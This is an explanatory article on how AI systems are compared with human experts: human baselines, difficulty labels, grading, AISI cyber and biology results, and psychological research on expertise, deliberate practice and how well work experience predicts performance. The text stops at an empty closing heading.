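# What "expert-level" means when AI is measured against human professionals

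## What human baselines and difficulty labels are

Governments and AI companies test AI systems on tasks that professionals do, and they often report the results by comparison with people. Claims that a system "beats experts" or works "at expert level" are based on a human baseline, a difficulty label, or both. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the AI. A difficulty label rates how hard a task is, usually for people. Evaluators commonly express it as years of work experience (an experience label) or as the time a skilled person takes (a time label).

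The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the most capable AI models since 2023, made a well-known claim of this kind in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the institute had that year tested the first model able to complete expert-level cybersecurity tasks, "typically requiring over 10 years of experience for a human practitioner". Models have since done much better. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. But what would make the 2025 claim true?

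An evaluator can easily check whether a model completes the tasks by running it. The bar is low, though, because AISI elsewhere words the finding as the first model to complete "any" expert-level tasks, so a model that occasionally solved one would qualify. The claim that the tasks typically require over ten years of experience is about people, and running the model can't test it. A direct test would give the tasks to security practitioners with two, five, eight and fifteen years of experience and look for the point at which they start to succeed. AISI instead defines its levels by the skill and experience a person would need. Its glossary describes the "expert" level as a veteran with at least ten years in the field and deep knowledge of its different areas.

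### Expert people, expert tasks, expert systems

That glossary entry shows how easily the meaning of "expert-level" shifts. An expert-level person has skill or standing in a field, which an evaluator can try to establish from credentials, years of experience, reputation or measured performance. An expert-level task is one that somebody without an expert's knowledge would probably fail. An expert-level AI system would do the work experts do about as well as they do.

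To call a task expert-level, we need evidence that less experienced people fail at it, and that they fail because they lack expertise rather than time or the right software. An expert's success alone is not enough, because experts can also do tasks that don't require their level of expertise. For example, a surgeon with twenty years of practice and a newly qualified nurse can both draw blood.

Judging an AI system's ability from the difficulty of a task it completes takes a further inference. This inference mostly works for people, because someone who can do the hard exercises in a field has usually worked up through the easier ones. AI systems do not reliably follow that order. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. In its post on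 Mythos Preview, AISI also cautions that its expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together.

An evaluator can compare a system with people directly instead of relying on a task label. AISI gave more than 280 open-ended biology questions to people with relevant PhDs (or professionals it considered equivalent), who scored 38%. The best systems scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. Whether this result shows "PhD-level" expertise depends on how well the questions represent what a biologist with a PhD knows and does.

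### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation, which many researchers call a benchmark, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that measures what an AI system can do. Some evaluations put questions to a language model and score the answers. Others test an agent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as web browsers, makes decisions one after another in a loop, and works out for itself how to reach a goal.

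Agents' results vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. A task's success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. AISI normally runs each task ten times, so three successes give a rate of 0.3. The system's score is the average rate over all tasks. AISI counts each task, rather than each attempt, as one observation when it computes the margin of error. A suite with only a few very hard tasks therefore gives an imprecise estimate of performance on such tasks, however many times the agent repeats them.

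A model's success rate also depends on its token budget, which limits how many tokens it may use in one attempt, much as an exam has a time limit. Tokens are the fragments of text, roughly words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

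A baseliner is a person recruited to attempt the tasks for a human baseline. The reference group is the population the baseliners are meant to represent, such as biology PhDs or working penetration testers (people companies pay to break into their systems). A baseline score means little unless the reader knows the reference group, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and what resources they could use during the test.

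### What people do in an evaluation

The PhD holders above took the test to provide a score to compare with the system's. Human experts also help measure how difficult tasks are. AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. These times and estimates form the difficulty scale, so any error in them is also an error in the scale.

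The remaining job is grading. When a task has no single right answer, someone has to decide what counts as good work, usually by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for each level of quality. AISI grades laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, on a ten-point rubric where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check whether the scores were accurate. Language models now do much of the grading, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate this automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

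An invented example includes all of these jobs. To test how well an AI agent prepares tax returns, an evaluator writes twenty tasks, each a folder of a client's papers. Two senior accountants read the folders and label each task by the years of practice it needs, marking twelve "under three years" and eight "ten years or more". Six accountants, each with about five years in the profession, then attempt every task once, and the agent attempts every task ten times. Two retired tax inspectors mark all the returns as pass or fail, without knowing who or what produced them.

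| Experience label | Accountants' passes | Agent's passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under three years (12 tasks) | 54 of 72 (75%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Ten years or more (8 tasks) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All 20 tasks | 72 of 120 (60%) | 128 of 200 (64%) |

The middle row of the table shows that accountants outperform the agent on the hardest tasks. Yet the evaluator could truthfully announce that the agent outperforms practising accountants, 64% to 60%, and that it completes tasks labelled as needing ten years of experience. Together, these claims would lead a reader to think the agent is better than accountants at the hardest work. The same row also gives reason to doubt the labels, because accountants with five years' practice passed more than a third of the time on tasks that supposedly need ten.

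The grading matters just as much. Suppose the inspectors decide that a return must include a note explaining any judgement calls. All of the accountants' passing returns have one, but 16 of the agent's don't. The agent falls to 112 passes out of 200, or 56%, which puts the accountants ahead even though neither the agent nor the accountants have changed.

### Difficulty worked out from results

The senior accountants judged difficulty by reading the tasks. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates it from who succeeded and who failed. The simplest version, the Rasch model, places each person's ability and each task's difficulty on one shared scale. In the form given in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), the probability of success depends only on the gap between the two: 1 / (1 + e^−(ability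 − difficulty)). Suppose Ana has ability 2 and Ben has ability 0, and they attempt an easy task with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2. Ana's ability exceeds the easy task's difficulty by 2, so her probability of success is 0.88. On the hard task the gap is zero, so her probability is 0.5. Ben's probability is 0.5 on the easy task and 0.12 on the hard one. In practice the analyst has only a large grid of passes and failures, and searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain it. The model assumes that the hard task is harder for everybody. If Ben regularly passed the hard task and failed the easy one while Ana did the reverse, no single scale would fit them both.

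The formula does not require human test-takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used language models instead, so its difficulty scores reflect what is hard for language models, which may not match what an accountant or a hacker finds hard. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines "ability" as performance within one benchmark's subject and test procedure, not as general intelligence. According to the same paper, difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of distinct models can be much less precise than those from the large human samples that exam boards use.

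### Whether the score means what it seems to

Construct validity, which psychologists have asked about in their own tests since the 1950s, is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts rulers, which measure length directly, with AI benchmarks, which measure abstract qualities indirectly and have no definite metric to fall back on. Expertise is one of those qualities. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a philosophical account, which it traces to the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test. On this account, a tester has to state the intended inference before anyone can assess it. This suits the tax example, where the 64% is sound evidence that the AI passes more of these twenty tasks than these six accountants, but poor evidence that it could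 replace a senior accountant.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of evidence for validity leaves many benchmarks "largely useless". That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since 53.4% of the reviewed articles presented some evidence of validity, though it was often only an argument that the tasks resembled real use.

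### Where the comparisons have consequences

AI companies' policies tie safety measures to capability thresholds, several of which are defined by human expertise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of "world-leading specialists". A model can cross the threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In 2025 Anthropic also had a threshold for fully automating "entry-level" AI research work. OpenAI's 2025 framework, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, set its "High" level for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".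 OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that its new models did not reach that level. "Entry-level" and "mid-career" describe people, so to apply them to a model, a company has to choose tasks, a reference group and someone to judge the work.

Some thresholds don't compare models with human professionals. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity by what a model can do to well-defended targets without human help. But OpenAI still used expert assessments, along with test results, to decide whether a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule this out and had paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

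Governments use the comparisons too. AISI tracks cyber capability to inform how governments prepare, and works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The wording sometimes changes when governments report the results. The British government's press release on the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, changed "over 10 years of experience" to "up to 10 years of experience", which could also describe a task that needs only two years.

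## What it takes to count as an expert

A requirement of ten years' experience defines experts only by how long they have worked. Medieval craft guilds combined several criteria. The psychologist Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, describes how an apprentice typically served a master for around seven years, left with a letter of recommendation, and then worked for other masters as a journeyman. To become a master, he usually had to submit his best work for inspection, and some guilds also set a test. A guild master therefore had experience, a credential, the acceptance of his peers and demonstrated skill. Researchers and employers now often rely on just one of these criteria, and which one they choose can change who counts as an expert.

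### Four criteria

Years of experience are the easiest criterion to check. Studies of expertise have typically required more than ten years in a field, a figure that goes back at least to an 1899 study of telegraph operators. Credentials, such as degrees and licences, show that the holder once met the issuer's requirements. Peer recognition means asking professionals whom they consider the best in their field, which is useful where outsiders can't judge skill themselves.

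Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) class credentials, education and ratings by others as indirect signs of expertise. Ericsson and Jacqui Smith proposed a direct alternative in 1991, which is reproducibly superior performance on representative tasks. An expert must repeatedly do better than others on tasks that capture the essence of the field. A world-class sprinter, for example, can run fast on almost any track. The tasks must also work under standard conditions, so that less skilled people can attempt the same ones. In chess, researchers show players a position and ask for the best move, and success at this correlates with tournament results better than other measures do.

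People can meet the indirect criteria and still perform badly. Ericsson reports that experts nominated by their peers are sometimes no better than novices at choosing stocks, treating psychotherapy patients or making forecasts, all of which are central to their work. In one study, expert auditors disagreed with each other more than auditors with less experience did. Reputation can also come from things other than skill. According to *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers*, people often associate surgical expertise with authority, prestige and the number of cases a surgeon has handled.

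Performance is the strongest of the four criteria because the other three are only reasons to expect good performance, but it is also the hardest to apply. A scientist famous for one discovery can't repeat it in a laboratory, and a hospital director's results depend on hundreds of other people. Someone also has to choose the representative tasks, and if they choose badly, they will identify the wrong people as experts.

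### Absolute and relative expertise

None of the four criteria specifies how good an expert has to be. The psychologist Michelene Chi distinguishes two approaches to studying expertise. Researchers who study absolute expertise examine how exceptional people, such as chess grandmasters, differ from everyone else. Those who study relative expertise compare more skilled people, whom they call experts, with less skilled people, whom they call novices. An expert in the relative sense need not be exceptional, and most students of a subject could in principle become one.

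In the relative sense, the same person can be a novice in one study and an expert in another. *Expert-Novice Studies* (Schunn and Nelson, 2006) mentions a classic study in which physics professors were the experts and graduate students the novices. In another, the "experts" were undergraduates who had done very well in an introductory course.

### What experts have that novices lack

The best-known evidence comes from chess. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. On randomly arranged pieces, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master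 had no advantage.

The master's memory was therefore not better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that skilled players remember chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as one unit. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the gaps between placements. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other. After longer pauses, the relations were much closer to what chance would produce. Measured this way, the master's first chunk in the middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over 75% of the master's chunks were of three familiar types, such as chains of pawns. The theory led Chase and Simon to expect that all the players would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled more.

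Three players are very few, and the master was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 26 players:

| Group | Pieces recalled, real positions | Pieces recalled, random positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masters (5 players) | 92% | 19% |
| Experts (9 players) | 57% | 14% |
| Class A players (12 players) | 32% | 12% |

The small advantage on random boards seems to be real. Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12. With an extra 400 rating points, players recalled about five more pieces from real positions, but only about one more from random ones. This supports the chunk theory, since a player who knows many patterns will find a few by chance even on a shuffled board.

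Simon and a colleague estimated from a computer simulation that a chess expert knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Dennis Holding argued that 2,500 would be enough if players could recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. But when Gobet and Simon tested this by moving or mirroring positions, players recalled them less well, so the larger estimate looks more plausible. The chunks also help players choose moves. Masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or fewer, but the moves they consider are better.

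Experts also see problems differently from novices. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked the students to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common.

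In a second study, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which appearance and underlying law varied separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the final question. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by appearance, while a physics professor sorted all but one problem by the law the researchers had intended.

Not all beginners sort problems the way Chi's undergraduates did. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh ran a similar exercise with three whole classes and found a much wider range of expertise among the students. Chi's result shows a difference between two small groups and shouldn't be used to test whether a particular person is an expert.

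If expertise consists largely of stored patterns and principles from one field, it shouldn't help much in another. Ericsson describes transfer outside an expert's narrow area as "surprisingly limited". In 1927, psychologists in Moscow gave top chess masters a set of mental tests, and the masters beat ordinary people only when the material involved chess. A description of someone as an expert is therefore incomplete unless it names the field, and often the part of the field.

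### Stages from novice to master

Evaluators often sort tasks into tiers such as "apprentice" and "expert", and psychologists have similar scales for people. Robert Hoffman's scale borrows terms from the guilds and runs from the naive person, who knows nothing about the field, through novice, initiate, apprentice and journeyman to expert and master. A journeyman can do a day's work unsupervised. An expert also makes unusually accurate judgements, has the respect of other professionals and can handle rare or tough cases. A master is qualified to teach the others or sets the standards for the field. Some people remain journeymen all their lives, so experience alone does not make someone an expert on Hoffman's scale. AISI's "expert" level, by contrast, requires at least ten years in the field.

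The other influential scale describes how people think at each level. In *A five-stage model of the mental activities involved in directed skill acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) argued that a learner normally passes through novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. The later and better-known version has novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrates these stages with driving in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. An instructor first breaks the task into features that a beginner can recognise without context, so a novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a given number. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver picks a goal and plans for it. A proficient driver senses that the car is entering a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do, while an expert lifts off the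 accelerator without having to decide.

The model is popular with people who train professionals. The review *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training* found that it was the most cited framework in that field, though it gives little guidance on how closely to supervise learners at each stage. The chess experiments broadly support the model, because masters recognise at a glance what weaker players have to work out.

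The evidence for fixed stages is much weaker. *Experiences from leading parental education groups* describes a model in which learners must acquire the skills of one stage before they move to the next. The Dreyfus brothers based this on descriptions of how people learn, and did not test it by following learners through the stages. In the second physics study, a fourth-year undergraduate sorted problems partly by physical law and partly by appearance, and a graduate student sorted them by law but misplaced four. These are only two people, but their results look more like points on a continuum than separate steps. The two versions of the model also have different stages, which suggests that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

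Experts don't always act without thinking, either. In the first physics study, the PhD students spent 45 seconds per problem on sorting, while the undergraduates spent 30. Ericsson cites studies in which experts thought aloud as they worked, and concludes that they actively monitor and control what they do. The philosophy paper *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* also rejects the idea that expert action is a kind of perception that doesn't draw on knowledge. Tiers can still be convenient for describing people, but evaluators can't assume that everyone at one level can do everything at the levels below.

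### Doing the work and talking about it

Someone can also understand a field well without being able to work in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of the field. People acquire this fluency by spending a long time talking with the field's practitioners. A journalist who has covered surgery for twenty years may be able to discuss an operation as a surgeon would without being able to perform one.

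Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, but did no gravitational-wave research himself. He and a physicist in the field each answered seven questions about it. Nine researchers in the field then compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written them. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and two thought Collins's was.

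This was one small test, and Collins was an unusually well-informed outsider. The test still shows that good written answers are poor evidence of contributory expertise. To establish that someone can do an experiment, an evaluator needs to watch them do it or check the results.

### Scoring judgement without an answer key

In many professions, nobody has a list of correct answers to compare judgements with. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess experts in such fields, which they called CWS after the statistician William Cochran and themselves. A good judge should give different ratings to different cases (discrimination) and similar ratings to the same case when it comes up again. CWS divides the first by the failure to do the second:

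CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose four doctors estimate the percentage chance that each of three patients has heart failure. Each patient's file appears twice, under different names. We can measure a doctor's discrimination by the variance of their average ratings for the three patients, and their inconsistency by the average variance within each patient's pair of ratings.

| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
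| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lund | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |
| Okafor | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Hale | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 49, 51 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reyes | 78, 82 | 48, 52 | 18, 22 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |

Lund's average ratings for the three patients are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 900. Lund's two ratings of each patient differ by 4, which gives a variance of 8, and 900 divided by 8 is 112.5. Okafor's ratings of the same patient differ by 20 points, so most of the variation is noise. Hale is very consistent but gives every patient the same rating, which is useless for deciding whom to treat.

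Reyes has the same score as Lund but ranks the patients in the opposite order, so they can't both be right. If Patient 3 is the one with heart failure, Reyes is wrong despite being consistent and discriminating. This could easily happen in practice. A doctor who judged patients by their height would also get a high score. A high CWS therefore shows only that someone is applying some rule reliably, though a low one is good evidence that they aren't an expert.

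Lee (2012) lists uses of this kind of measure in livestock judging, auditing, hiring and medicine, but points out that repeating the questions takes a lot of time. People may also remember a case and repeat their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

### Hard cases

A manager who has run a company's computer security for twenty years has the respect of his colleagues and probably some certificates. He may be no better than a specialist in her second year at finding a flaw in a compiled program, because he has rarely done such work. But he may be excellent at deciding which of fifty known weaknesses to fix first. Whether he is an expert depends on which of these tasks the evaluator has in mind.

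A 19-year-old with no degree who has never had a job keeps winning international hacking competitions, where she reliably beats professionals at breaking into the programs the organisers provide. Her age doesn't rule out expertise. Chi found that children who knew a great deal about chess or dinosaurs organised their knowledge in many of the same ways as adult experts. The value of her wins as evidence depends on how closely the competitions resemble professional work. Contestants know that each program has a flaw to find, and they don't have to worry about crashing a hospital's network. She is certainly an expert at competition hacking, but an evaluator would need other tasks to find out whether she is an expert penetration tester.

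A PhD holder's specialty may not match the subject being tested. An ecologist knows more virology than a lawyer does, and can read a virology paper and criticise its statistics, but she is a novice compared with a working virologist. She would count as an expert if the reference group were "biology PhDs" and the comparison were with the public, but not if the test were about growing viruses. It therefore matters that AISI recruited people with relevant PhDs for its biology questions.

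The hardest case is a professional in a field without feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only if the task is predictable and people get quick, accurate feedback. A psychotherapist sees some patients improve but rarely learns whether they would have improved anyway. According to *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance*, therapists' training and experience were unrelated to how well their patients did. A therapist can therefore meet the first three criteria and have a high CWS without being better than a beginner at helping patients.

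Expertise also tends to break down in long-range political forecasting, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), although the paper selects some of the experts for its own AI evaluations by academic tenure or decades of reporting on one subject. If a model matches veteran forecasters at predicting politics twenty years ahead, it has equalled professionals who may not be much better than anyone else.

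## How well years of experience predict performance

The idea that expertise takes ten years comes mainly from chess. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase, who ran the memory experiments on chess players, wrote that nobody seemed to have become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* (Chang and Lane, 2018) reports that they thought players needed 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice to store enough patterns to play at master strength. This "ten-year rule" described the minimum for some of the best players in the world, not how long an ordinary professional takes to become good at a job.

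### From years to hours of practice

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) collected similar evidence from other fields. Composers took about 20 years from their first music lessons to their first outstanding piece. On average, the most important scientists of the nineteenth century published their first work at 25 and their greatest at 35. Exceptions were rare and small. Bobby Fischer, for example, reached the top level in chess about a year early.

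The same paper argues that time alone does not produce expertise. It cites a study in which typesetters with around ten years' experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once they could earn a bonus for improving.

Ericsson and colleagues attributed top performance to deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance, with feedback and many repetitions. Ordinary work is a poor substitute because mistakes have consequences, so people stick to methods they already know. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness, while a practice session of the same length offers several hundred pitches.

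To test the theory, Ericsson and colleagues asked 30 young violinists at a Berlin music academy how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they started playing. The violinists were in three groups of different ability, and the weakest group was training to teach music.

| Group | Hours of practice alone by age 18 | By age 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best violinists | 7,410 | over 10,000 |
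| Good violinists | 5,301 | about 7,800 |
| Future music teachers | 3,420 | about 4,600 |

The violinists estimated these totals from memory. When they kept a diary for a week, they recorded about five hours less practice than they had estimated, although the error was similar in all three groups. The study also can't show that practice caused the differences, since children who play well may be keener to practise.

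A second study, of pianists, shows why years of playing are a poor substitute for hours of practice. The experts had all played for more than 14 years, but the amateurs had played for between 5 and 20.

Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008) turned the violinists' average into a rule that 10,000 hours is the "magic number" for expertise. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reject this rule in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. The figure was an average for students who had not finished training, and Ericsson thought 25,000 hours was a better estimate for winning an international piano competition. Gladwell also counted public performances and paid work, which the original study had excluded. But Ericsson is partly to blame, because he gave the minimum as "10 years (or 10,000 h)" of intense training in a magazine article, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020)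 quote in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

Someone who works 40 hours a week reaches 10,000 hours in about five years, but hardly any of those hours are deliberate practice. The research on musicians and chess players therefore offers little support for a rule that ten years of employment makes someone an expert. Testing that rule requires evidence from workplaces, most of which is correlational.

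### What a correlation of 0.2 means

A correlation (r) measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing someone's experience doesn't help predict whether they perform above or below average. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in performance that differences in experience can account for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%.

If experience and performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the chance that the more experienced of two randomly chosen people performs better is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For a correlation of 0.2, that chance is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

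Two random people often have similar amounts of experience, so it's fairer to also compare people whose experience differs widely. In a profession where people average eight years' experience with a standard deviation of five, someone with 13 years would outperform someone with three 61% of the time. For that figure to reach 95%, the correlation would have to be about 0.76. The correlations for work experience below are all much lower.

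### The dispute over deliberate practice

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants in total. A later correction (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018, *Corrigendum*) changed the figures slightly. The last column of the table below uses the formula above to convert the corrected shares into comparisons of two people.

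| Domain | Participants | Variation explained, 2014 | Variation explained, corrected | More practised person does better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18% | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 5% | 57% |
| Professions | 321 | under 1% | 1% | 53% |

The result for professions is the most relevant to AI evaluations but has the weakest evidence. It is based on seven correlations for programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. The original average was 0.05 with a p-value of 0.62, which implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The true correlation could be zero or as high as the one for education.

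Even in chess, where practice matters most, people need very different amounts of it. Hambrick and colleagues describe a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which those who became masters had taken from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to do so.

Ericsson and Harwell object that most of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice. In their view, deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher who sets goals for the individual student, and repeatable practice tasks with immediate feedback. The meta-analysis included hours nursing students spent in lectures and athletes spent watching their sport on television. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria for practice (with or without a regular teacher) and for performance, practice explained 29% of the variation in performance.

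Ericsson and Harwell then raised this to 61% by correcting for measurement error. Errors in people's memories of their practice weaken the observed correlation, so a researcher who knows how large the errors are can calculate the correlation without them. But Ericsson and Harwell had to assume how reliable the memories were, and chose 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Macnamara et al. found some evidence that errors in memory may instead strengthen the correlation. Practice explained 20% of the variation in studies that interviewed people about their past, but only 5% in studies that recorded practice as it happened.

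Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had changed his definition over the years, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes letting performers design it themselves. In an earlier response to the meta-analysis, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had cited as support. This is a strong criticism, because a theory can't be tested if its author can disqualify unfavourable studies afterwards. But it doesn't show that lectures and television belong in the total, and the 29% figure seems a reasonable estimate for good solitary practice.

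Neither side of the dispute gives us a reason to expect years of employment to improve performance much. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job "naïve practice" and don't expect it to produce expertise. Macnamara et al. doubt that better forms of practice explain most of the differences in performance between people.

### Experience at work

"Experience" can mean several things even within one job. Labour economists usually calculate it as a worker's age minus years of education minus five, as Econlib's *Work Experience and Job Performance* (2013) points out. That measure counts six years of unemployment as six years of experience.

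The review *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quiñones, Ford and Teachout, 2001; first published 1995) proposed a finer classification. Researchers can measure experience by time, by amount (such as how often someone has done a task) or by type (such as how difficult the tasks were), and they can do this for a single task, a whole job or an organisation. For example, a mechanic's 12 years in the trade measure time in a job, three years with the present employer measure time in an organisation, and 40 gearbox replacements measure the amount of experience with one task.

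Quiñones and colleagues combined 22 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between experience and job performance, after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was much higher when experience was measured by how much work people had done (0.43) or at the level of the task (0.41). A correlation of 0.27 means that, of two people picked at random, the more experienced one performs better 59% of the time. When experience is measured by the amount of work done, the figure is 64%.

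Most older studies measured how long people had been in their current job. Employers reading applications and evaluators recruiting baseliners usually see experience gained elsewhere. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, found almost no relationship between this kind of experience and later performance, with a correlation of 0.06 across 44 samples and 11,785 workers. Restricting the analysis to experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation only to 0.07. Prior experience predicted performance in training slightly better, at 0.11, and predicted job performance somewhat better when people had just started the new job.

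The researchers suggest some reasons in a post for the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog. Having held a job does not mean someone did it well, and jobs with the same title can differ greatly between organisations. Another likely reason is that these studies cover only people who were hired. An employer who hires an applicant with little experience has probably seen some other strength, such as an impressive interview, so the inexperienced people in the data may be unusually able. The correlation between experience and performance could be higher among all applicants.

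The gap between 0.27 and 0.06 also suggests that much of what people learn at work is specific to one project, codebase or organisation. An engineer who has spent eight years at a company knows which parts of its software tend to break and whom to ask about them, but that knowledge is much less useful at the next company. This would explain why experience loses most of its predictive value when people move, though we can't be sure, since the two reviews cover different workers and use different measures.

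### Doctors and programmers

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies that compared doctors' age or years in practice with their medical knowledge, their adherence to recommended care, or how their patients fared. In 32 of the studies, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure the study used, and in only one did they do better on every measure.

The review is strong evidence against using years in practice as a stand-in for the quality of routine care, but it does not show that doctors get worse with each year of practice. Most such studies compare doctors of different ages at one point in time, so they mix the effects of experience with the effects of when a doctor trained. A doctor who qualified in 1970 learned treatments that later research discredited, and may not have kept up. Tests of current guidelines also favour people who studied them recently, and they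 measure little of what a veteran may do better, such as recognising a rare disease or calming a frightened patient.

Programmers more closely resemble the people AI is compared with in many evaluations. Dieste and colleagues (2017) analysed ten experiments in which students and professionals wrote code for set problems. The researchers measured the quality of the code and how much of each problem people completed. Years of programming in industry had no apparent effect on either, but programming experience from university seemed to help, as did experience with relevant tools such as testing frameworks.

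Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had reported something similar in their book *Peopleware* (1987), after running programming contests between developers from many companies. Developers with ten years' experience did no better than those with two. Only those who had used their programming language for less than six months did worse.

Both sets of exercises were small and self-contained. They didn't test whether programmers knew an old codebase or could foresee that a design would cause trouble three years later, though senior programmers spend much of their time on such work. Many AI evaluations also use small, self-contained exercises, and for these the results give little reason to expect a programmer with ten years of experience to succeed where one with two years fails.

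### Why the results differ

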